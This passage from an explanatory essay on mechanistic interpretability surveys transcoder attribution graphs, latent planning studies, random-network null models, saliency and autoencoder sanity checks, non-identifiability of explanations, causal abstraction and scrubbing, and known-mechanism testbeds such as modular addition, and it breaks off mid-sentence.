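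Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Its average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders. The shorter path is a fair summary if the model only repeats and strengthens the same information in each layer. But the separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

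The evidence from trained language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage from a standard software licence with the word "sell". The separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside some memorised text, while the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Steering the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely in an invented one, so the model can respond to these features. However, the separate transcoders could still be adding a step that the model does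 not take.

Separate transcoders also have problems. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a transcoder's Jacobian matched its layer's at only about 0.3 in the language model Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of this match came from features that closely copied single neurons, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. Most of these remaining features also changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. Of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second version.

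Given Olah's point about shared neurons, 0.3 does not mean 30% of a perfect explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured only responses to very small changes, not the results of interventions. Even so, a graph made mostly of features that copy neurons has a firmer connection to the original model than one made of features that appear in some training runs but not others. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble single neurons less (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful.

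### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A graph can still be useful as a hypothesis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about the man's hunger that ended with "like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph for "rabbit" contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. This suggested that the model already had candidate endings at that point, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

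To test this, the researchers suppressed both features and added a "green" feature taken from another poem. This changed the final word only when they intervened at the line break, as the hypothesis predicts. They also tested whether the planned word affected the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead chose a word that led towards "habit". When they added the "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems, the new line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases, and often its whole structure changed.

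These tests are convincing because they changed the text that the original model wrote, and error nodes cannot guarantee such an effect. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their feature groups before measuring the effects. The 70% figure shows that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers supply, but it does not measure how often Haiku plans without help. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned or the transcoder had missed the features. Across all the prompts they tried, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter, and they published examples from these successes.

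### Latent planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this kind of finding into a definition. A model plans, in their sense, only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, and not just as the next token.
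- **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context that suits it.

Decoding a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its later tokens even though the model does not need to plan them.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer, so their graphs avoid the particular shortcut that comes from writing across layers. The graphs contained "accountant" features that promoted "an" through other features.

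They then ablated the planned-word features in the models, which made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying those features' activations by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed, but multiplying the activations of random features did not help. Neither ablating nor amplifying the planned-word features had much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature directly raises the logit of "an". When they repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, the effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passed through those features. The models also used planned-word features to choose "is" in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". It is less plausible there that the model treats the two words as a single unit, as it might with "an accountant".

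When writing rhyming couplets, the Qwen models, unlike Haiku, usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detected the approaching line break caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen had to establish this step with separate experiments.

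When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention and from the original lines, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the altered lines did not lead to that rhyme any better than the originals did.

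This result is evidence against strong backward planning, but the test may miss weaker forms because many lines can lead to many rhymes. In a few couplets, the larger models also had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Adding such features to simple stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase that led up to the word, and the larger models did so more often. Lindsey and colleagues did not run the same test on Haiku, so the contrast between the two studies may be partly due to their different methods.

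## Random networks and rival explanations

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment on a dead fish in a brain scanner. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the brain where the signal seemed to respond to the task. A typical scan has about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, noise alone will produce about 6,500 false alarms.

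Testing attention heads one at a time has the same problem. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is involved in a task, and a researcher tests each at $p < 0.05$. The expected number of false findings is $144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or 99.9%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to $0.05/144 \approx 0.00035$. A comparison with 1,000 random draws can't reach that threshold, because its lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.001. Huang avoided the problem by choosing five heads on one set of prompts and testing them as a group on another.

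A correction of this kind removes findings due to chance, but not real patterns that are unrelated to anything the network has learned.

### The same analysis on a random network

Researchers can detect such patterns with a null model, a comparison system known to lack the claimed structure. They run the whole analysis on it unchanged, and if the result is just as good, the original result is not evidence for the structure. The usual null model is the same network with random weights.

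In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and averaged its vectors over each sentence. They then looked for directions that correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the resulting grid showed scattered apparent sentiment directions, which would probably not survive a correction. But a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average partly reflects whether the sentence contained "terrible" or "wonderful".

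A fair test of a trained network should therefore compare it with random networks, and not only with guessing. The *p*-value works as in Huang's comparison with random sets of heads, with random networks in their place. If 6 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, it is 7/101, or about 0.07. Twenty random networks are just enough for a result below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 random networks on three properties that probes can find in trained models:

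| Property and model | Compared with a trivial baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Even the token vectors do far better | The final layers do better |

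In the third test, the random networks kept the trained token vectors, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The model seems to learn something about geography in its later layers, but a researcher who compared it with guessing would have credited those layers with a great deal that was already in the token vectors.

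### Saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this kind of check well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a study of image classifiers. A saliency map shades each pixel by how much it supposedly mattered to the network's decision. The researchers reasoned that a useful map must depend on the network's weights. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation based on it changes whenever the weights do. They compared maps from trained classifiers before and after randomising the weights, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

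The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Only two of the methods tested passed fully. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that, for a handwritten zero, most methods gave much the same map whether the network had learned the true labels or random ones. In some cases, a numerical measure could distinguish maps that looked alike.

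Whether a method passes the test can depend on the pictures, however. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map that correctly highlights the object for a trained network will look the same as one that merely traces edges. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. It did fail on the original pictures, but that failure did not show that it ignores the weights in general.

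### Autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are among the main tools for finding features in language models. An autoencoder of this kind learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\,d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Researchers often use a judge model to score automated descriptions of these features, much as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores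 distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

The scores did fall to about chance in one control, where Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. A random network therefore needs consistent token vectors to produce describable features, and many of those features stand for single words. One feature in an untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. A description that mentions the word will score well, even though nothing in the network has distinguished the three meanings.

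Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one token. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, and some features responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. In random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. So the features differed even where the average scores did not. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

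### What different null models control for

Randomising every weight removes so much structure that researchers can use it to answer only a broad question. If the claim is about a behaviour, randomising also removes the behaviour to be explained, since a GPT-2 with random weights can't copy "cloud" from a prompt. Researchers can make milder null models by destroying only one kind of structure.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better result in the real analysis suggests |
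|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | The probe found a real link to the labels |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Training contributed to the finding |
| Random layers, trained token vectors | The vocabulary as the model learned it | The layers added something to the token vectors |
| One layer or block random | The rest of the trained network | The finding depends on what that block learned |
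| Random rotation of the activation vectors | All distances and angles between vectors | Individual neurons matter, and not just the space they span |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the model had learned by then | The structure developed later in training |

A null model has to suit the method being tested. Rotating the activations is a good test of claims about single neurons, and the random directions that undermined the labels in BERT served much the same purpose. Rotation can't test a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction and score the same.

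Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. One version kept its dictionary of directions at random values, another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active, and a third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for the quality of their feature descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for finding known concepts with probes on a few features, and 0.73 and 0.72 for using features to edit facts.

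The third version, the restricted autoencoder, could still learn a good deal, even though its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. A direction could become $0.8r + 0.6c$, where $r$ is the random start and $c$ is a meaningful direction at right angles to it. This has a cosine of 0.6 with $c$, whereas a purely random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

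A second experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers knew the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features.

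### Structure that random networks preserve

A finding in a random network can be true. If an input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder that finds these features has correctly described the activations. Words in text are sparse in this sense because any particular word is absent most of the time. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that autoencoders might be accurately describing the simple computation a random network performs.

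Random networks may introduce some apparent structure of their own, as well as preserving structure in their inputs. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless random inputs through a small random network, the outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely as the outputs for inputs built from sparse features. They found some evidence for both explanations and left open which matters more in random transformers.

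Whether either kind of structure is a problem depends on the claim. A random network's activations can identify the word "trainers", but a random network cannot have learned a concept of trainers. A matching result from a random network therefore removes the support for the claim that a trained model has learned the concept, but not for the claim that its activations identify the word. Similarly, BERT does no better than random networks on sentiment, but this does not show that it makes no use of sentiment. It may well use information that was already easy to read from the words, and an intervention could test that.

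### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four problems that critics often group together as "fragility". The examples in the table apply them to the copying task.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance or on arbitrary settings | The top five heads change with a new set of prompts | More data, repeated runs, corrections for multiple tests |
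| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The researcher looks for one copying head, but twenty heads share the work | Allow other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two heads can supply the word, and a circuit with just one of them scores 100% | Ask questions on which the explanations disagree |
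| Mismatch: the measurement is not about what the claim is about | A probe reads "cloud" from a layer, and the researcher reports that the layer does the copying | Use a null model, or make a weaker claim |

The random BERT case involved both estimation error and mismatch. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems because more data cannot resolve it.

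In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so enough data would reveal the right values. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to define an interpretability task by specifying the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest average error.

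In their smallest example, two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy a number $X$ that is 0 or 1, and an OR gate combines the copies into the output $Y$. They test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero.

| | Output for $X = 1$ | Output for $X = 0$ | $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
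| Circuit with $B$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the ordinary outputs perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Forcing each component to 1 does, because only the circuit with both components gives the right output every time. In a large network, though, researchers usually don't know which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

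Real circuit searches can produce what look like rivals of this kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues changed the search settings for the task about years. Two of the resulting circuits, one with 28 connections and one with 10, had only three connections in common, yet they disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts. However, six of the seven circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, whatever their size, so the score may hardly depend on the circuit. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would help test this.

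### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted explanations in two ways, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The first way starts with circuits. To find them, the researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. Each neuron's activations had to divide into a low group and a high group, standing for 0 and 1, and its gate had to be consistent with the readings of the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They did not count a swap of 0 and 1 as a new reading, and they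 left out readings that spread one gate over several neurons.

The second way starts with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both are". The researchers searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To check a match, they replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on another input and tested whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches across two algorithms, with some for each.

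As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second, excluding networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Sutter and colleagues have since proved a related result for causal abstraction, the general method behind the second count. This method can match algorithms to random networks.

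These results show that the usual criteria do not guarantee a single explanation, but the enormous totals depend a lot on how the researchers counted. In another XOR network, one neuron could be read as NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) with a cut-off of −0.003, or as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) with a cut-off of 0.321. Its activation was evidently highest for no 1s, lower for one and lowest for two. Describing the neuron as counting the 1s would cover both readings, but the method allowed only two-valued gates, which added to the number of rival explanations.

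XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. Networks that do more may therefore have fewer rival explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few small layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why it would.

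### Validation and identification

Passing a test does not establish an explanation if other explanations can pass it too. Lin and Liu put this as "validation is not identification". A validation score records what happened when researchers intervened, but to conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, researchers also need assumptions that rule out the alternatives. These include the assumptions that patching does not activate dormant pathways and that an autoencoder's dictionary contains the network's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative set. A 2025 study by Leask and colleagues tested the second assumption and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

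Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. For Huang's five copying heads, one assumption might be that spoofing caused little of the measured harm.

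None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, but six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They found that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

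The second audit is weak evidence. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, used a single coder for them, and do not claim that these papers represent the field. Counting dedicated sections also measures form more than substance, and Lin and Liu admit that a required section could become boilerplate. Their logical point does not depend on the counts.

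### When one explanation among several is enough

Many researchers do not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if people can use it to predict and control what the network does. Wu and colleagues defended their patched directions partly on these grounds.

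The reply works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about whatever the user plans to do. Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, the circuits in the two-pathway example don't. Suppose $Y$ is some harmful behaviour, and an engineer has a circuit diagram that contains only $A$. The diagram predicts the model's ordinary outputs perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that removing $A$ will stop the behaviour, which $B$ can produce alone. For a model like this, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence. The engineer would then know that either pathway may be enough, and would try blocking both.

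## What turns a tested effect into a verified mechanism

To choose between rival explanations, researchers need cases where the explanations' predictions differ. An intervention effect, such as "ablating this head lowers the probability of 'cloud'", provides few of these because it describes the result of only one kind of change. A mechanism claim also specifies which variable each part computes and how later parts combine the results. It should therefore predict what the network does on inputs and under interventions that were not used to form the claim.

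On the usual account of how a model continues the prompt "river lamp stone cloud . river lamp stone", an earlier head records at each word which word came before it, and an induction head then attends to "cloud" because the record there is "stone". Suppose researchers swap the records at the first "stone" and at "cloud". The first "stone" now has the record "stone", so the induction head should attend to it and the model should answer "stone". Someone who knew only that both heads matter would expect some error but could not predict which one.

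A swap like this also bears on whether the record *represents* the preceding word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper, sets three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. After the swap, the record is false and leads to a specific wrong answer.

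### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal way to compare a network with a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced its main test, the interchange intervention, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), using the example of a network that adds three numbers. In a small version of that example, the proposed algorithm computes $s = a + b$, then outputs $s + c$.

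The researcher runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, say (4, 5, 6). They copy the activations that supposedly hold $s$ from the source run into the base run, and make the same change in the algorithm. This changes $s$ from 3 to 9 in the algorithm, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The three networks below all add correctly, but only two give 12 after the copy.

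| Hidden neurons | Neurons claimed to hold $a+b$ | Hidden values after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ and $c$ | The first | (9, 3) | 12 |
| $a$ and $b+c$ | The first | (4, 5) | 9 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | The first two | (4, 5, 3) | 12 |

The second network fails because its first neuron holds only $a$. A single swap could have missed this. With the source (4, 2, 6), the algorithm's output is 6 + 3 = 9, and the second network also gives 9. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

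The third network passes every swap, although its hidden layer only stores the inputs and its output neuron adds all three at once. The test correctly shows that the output depends on the first two neurons only through their sum, but it doesn't show that the hidden layer did the addition. A probe for $a - b$ would distinguish the first network from the third, because the third retains that information and the first does not.

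*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under all matching interventions, this may not show where the detailed model represents each variable. Constructive causal abstraction is stricter because it requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own separate group of variables in the detailed model, but the third network meets even this requirement.

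Trained networks seldom store a variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues later developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of activation space and swaps activations along the rotated axes. They used it on a network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the activation space.

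### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and check for the predicted change in the output. In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) instead keep the variables that matter according to the hypothesis, randomise everything else, and check that the output stays the same.

In the adding example, the hypothesis implies that the output depends on the first part of the hidden layer only through $a + b$ and on the rest only through $c$. So on the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can replace the first part with its value on any input where $a + b = 3$, such as (0, 3, 8), and the rest with its value on any input where $c = 3$, such as (5, 1, 3). The first network then has hidden values (3, 3) and still outputs 6. The second has (0, 4) and outputs 4, so it fails again. The third has (0, 3, 3) and passes again.

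For a language model, the usual score is the share of its performance that survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the researcher shuffles the outputs among the inputs. If the loss is 3.0 with shuffled outputs, 1.5 for the scrubbed model and 1.0 for the intact model, the score is (3.0 − 1.5)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 75%. Chan and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads on a small attention-only model. A simple version recovered only part of the loss, and they had to refine it.

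A high score can also come from a vague hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a component depends on the entire input, the component's activation can be replaced only with its activation on the same input, so nothing changes and the score is 100%. The score is informative only alongside a measure of how much the hypothesis allows activations to vary.

### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

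Distributed alignment search uses an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into new coordinates, with one group of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues used rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, every network matches every algorithm for its task under fairly mild conditions. The network must solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm, and the possible inputs must be countable. Each layer must also give different inputs different activations and be able to lead to every possible output.

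The proof relies on the fact that an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm by itself. If every input has its own hidden vector, the map can recover the input from that vector, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map only has to translate the new coordinates back into some hidden vector that leads to the right output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

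Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks, for the indirect-object task. Their algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the two names. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training, while a linear map was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model.

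Learning these maps was harder than the theorem might suggest. On the task with two pairs of objects, an algorithm that first stores a copy of the first object and then computes the answer in one step stayed near 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used, since the network's activations seem to contain the first object. On the indirect-object task, accuracy was low when the test prompts contained names that were absent from the training prompts, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names.

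The best reply builds on that failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem, and even that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map connects them. Researchers can, after all, use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But the paper argues that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging sameness, the same algorithm should work for arrows pointing up or down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. The paper cites Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict when language models would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

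The case for linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. According to the same paper, no pretrained large language model is known to encode a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues doubt that linearity can be assumed in general. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

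Requiring the map to be linear is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the hypothesised variable. With maps more flexible than a rotation, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

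Méloux and colleagues distinguish two remedies: restricting the permitted explanations, which helps when many of them fit the same data, and using more targeted interventions, which helps when the network itself has several sufficient pathways. For alignment maps, the practical minimum is to test on inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs and to run the same search on a random network.

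### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check these methods on networks whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know where every variable is located. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method that works on them may fail on a network that spreads each variable over many neurons.

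The small transformers in InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) learn by ordinary gradient descent, but their training includes interchange interventions, which push chosen components to hold a program's variables and keep the other components from affecting the output. Geng and colleagues tested the known circuits of ten of these models by replacing the activations outside each circuit with resampled ones. The circuits gave the same answer as the intact model on 97.33% to 100% of new prompts, so a correct diagram can fall a few points short of perfect agreement. The same study found that an altered circuit can sometimes get a higher faithfulness score than the correct one.

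In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the mechanism simple without choosing it beforehand. They trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task after they mean-ablated all the others. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall loss.

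One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two neurons in an early layer, one that detects any quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed when the researchers removed the circuit's few connections. This explanation comes close to a full mechanism because it names a variable for each part and gives a reason for each connection.

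Another circuit led to a prediction about errors. To decide how many brackets to close, the model estimated nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. That average shrinks as more text is added, so a long list should make the model underestimate the depth, and it did.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits were also found in the sparse models, and an ordinary model may close strings differently. Gao and colleagues report early attempts to connect the two kinds of model, but these are far from explaining a large model already in use.

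### Modular addition

The best-supported mechanism in a network not designed for interpretability concerns clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned to add this way with 113 in place of 12. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly, a pattern called grokking.

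According to their account, the network treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency $k$ and a clock of size $n$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/n$. The network represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, and combines them with identities such as

$$\cos w_k(a+b) = \cos w_k a\,\cos w_k b - \sin w_k a\,\sin w_k b$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly

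$$\sum_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, with only the frequency $k = 1$, the right answer, 2, scores 1, and the wrong answer, 3, scores nearly as high, at 0.87. Adding $k = 5$ raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the wrong answer's to 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined in most detail used five frequencies.

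Several kinds of evidence supported the account. The weights that turn numbers into vectors had almost all their structure at a few frequencies. Products of sines and cosines at a single frequency closely approximated the activations of most neurons. The matrix that maps neurons to answers mainly used ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest of the signal slightly improved it. The account also provided measures of how much of the mechanism had formed, and these changed steadily well before the jump in accuracy.

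Few published mechanisms have this much support, and no other algorithm seemed to fit. But in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that very similar networks can do the same task differently. They called Nanda and colleagues' mechanism the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines, and its scores are roughly

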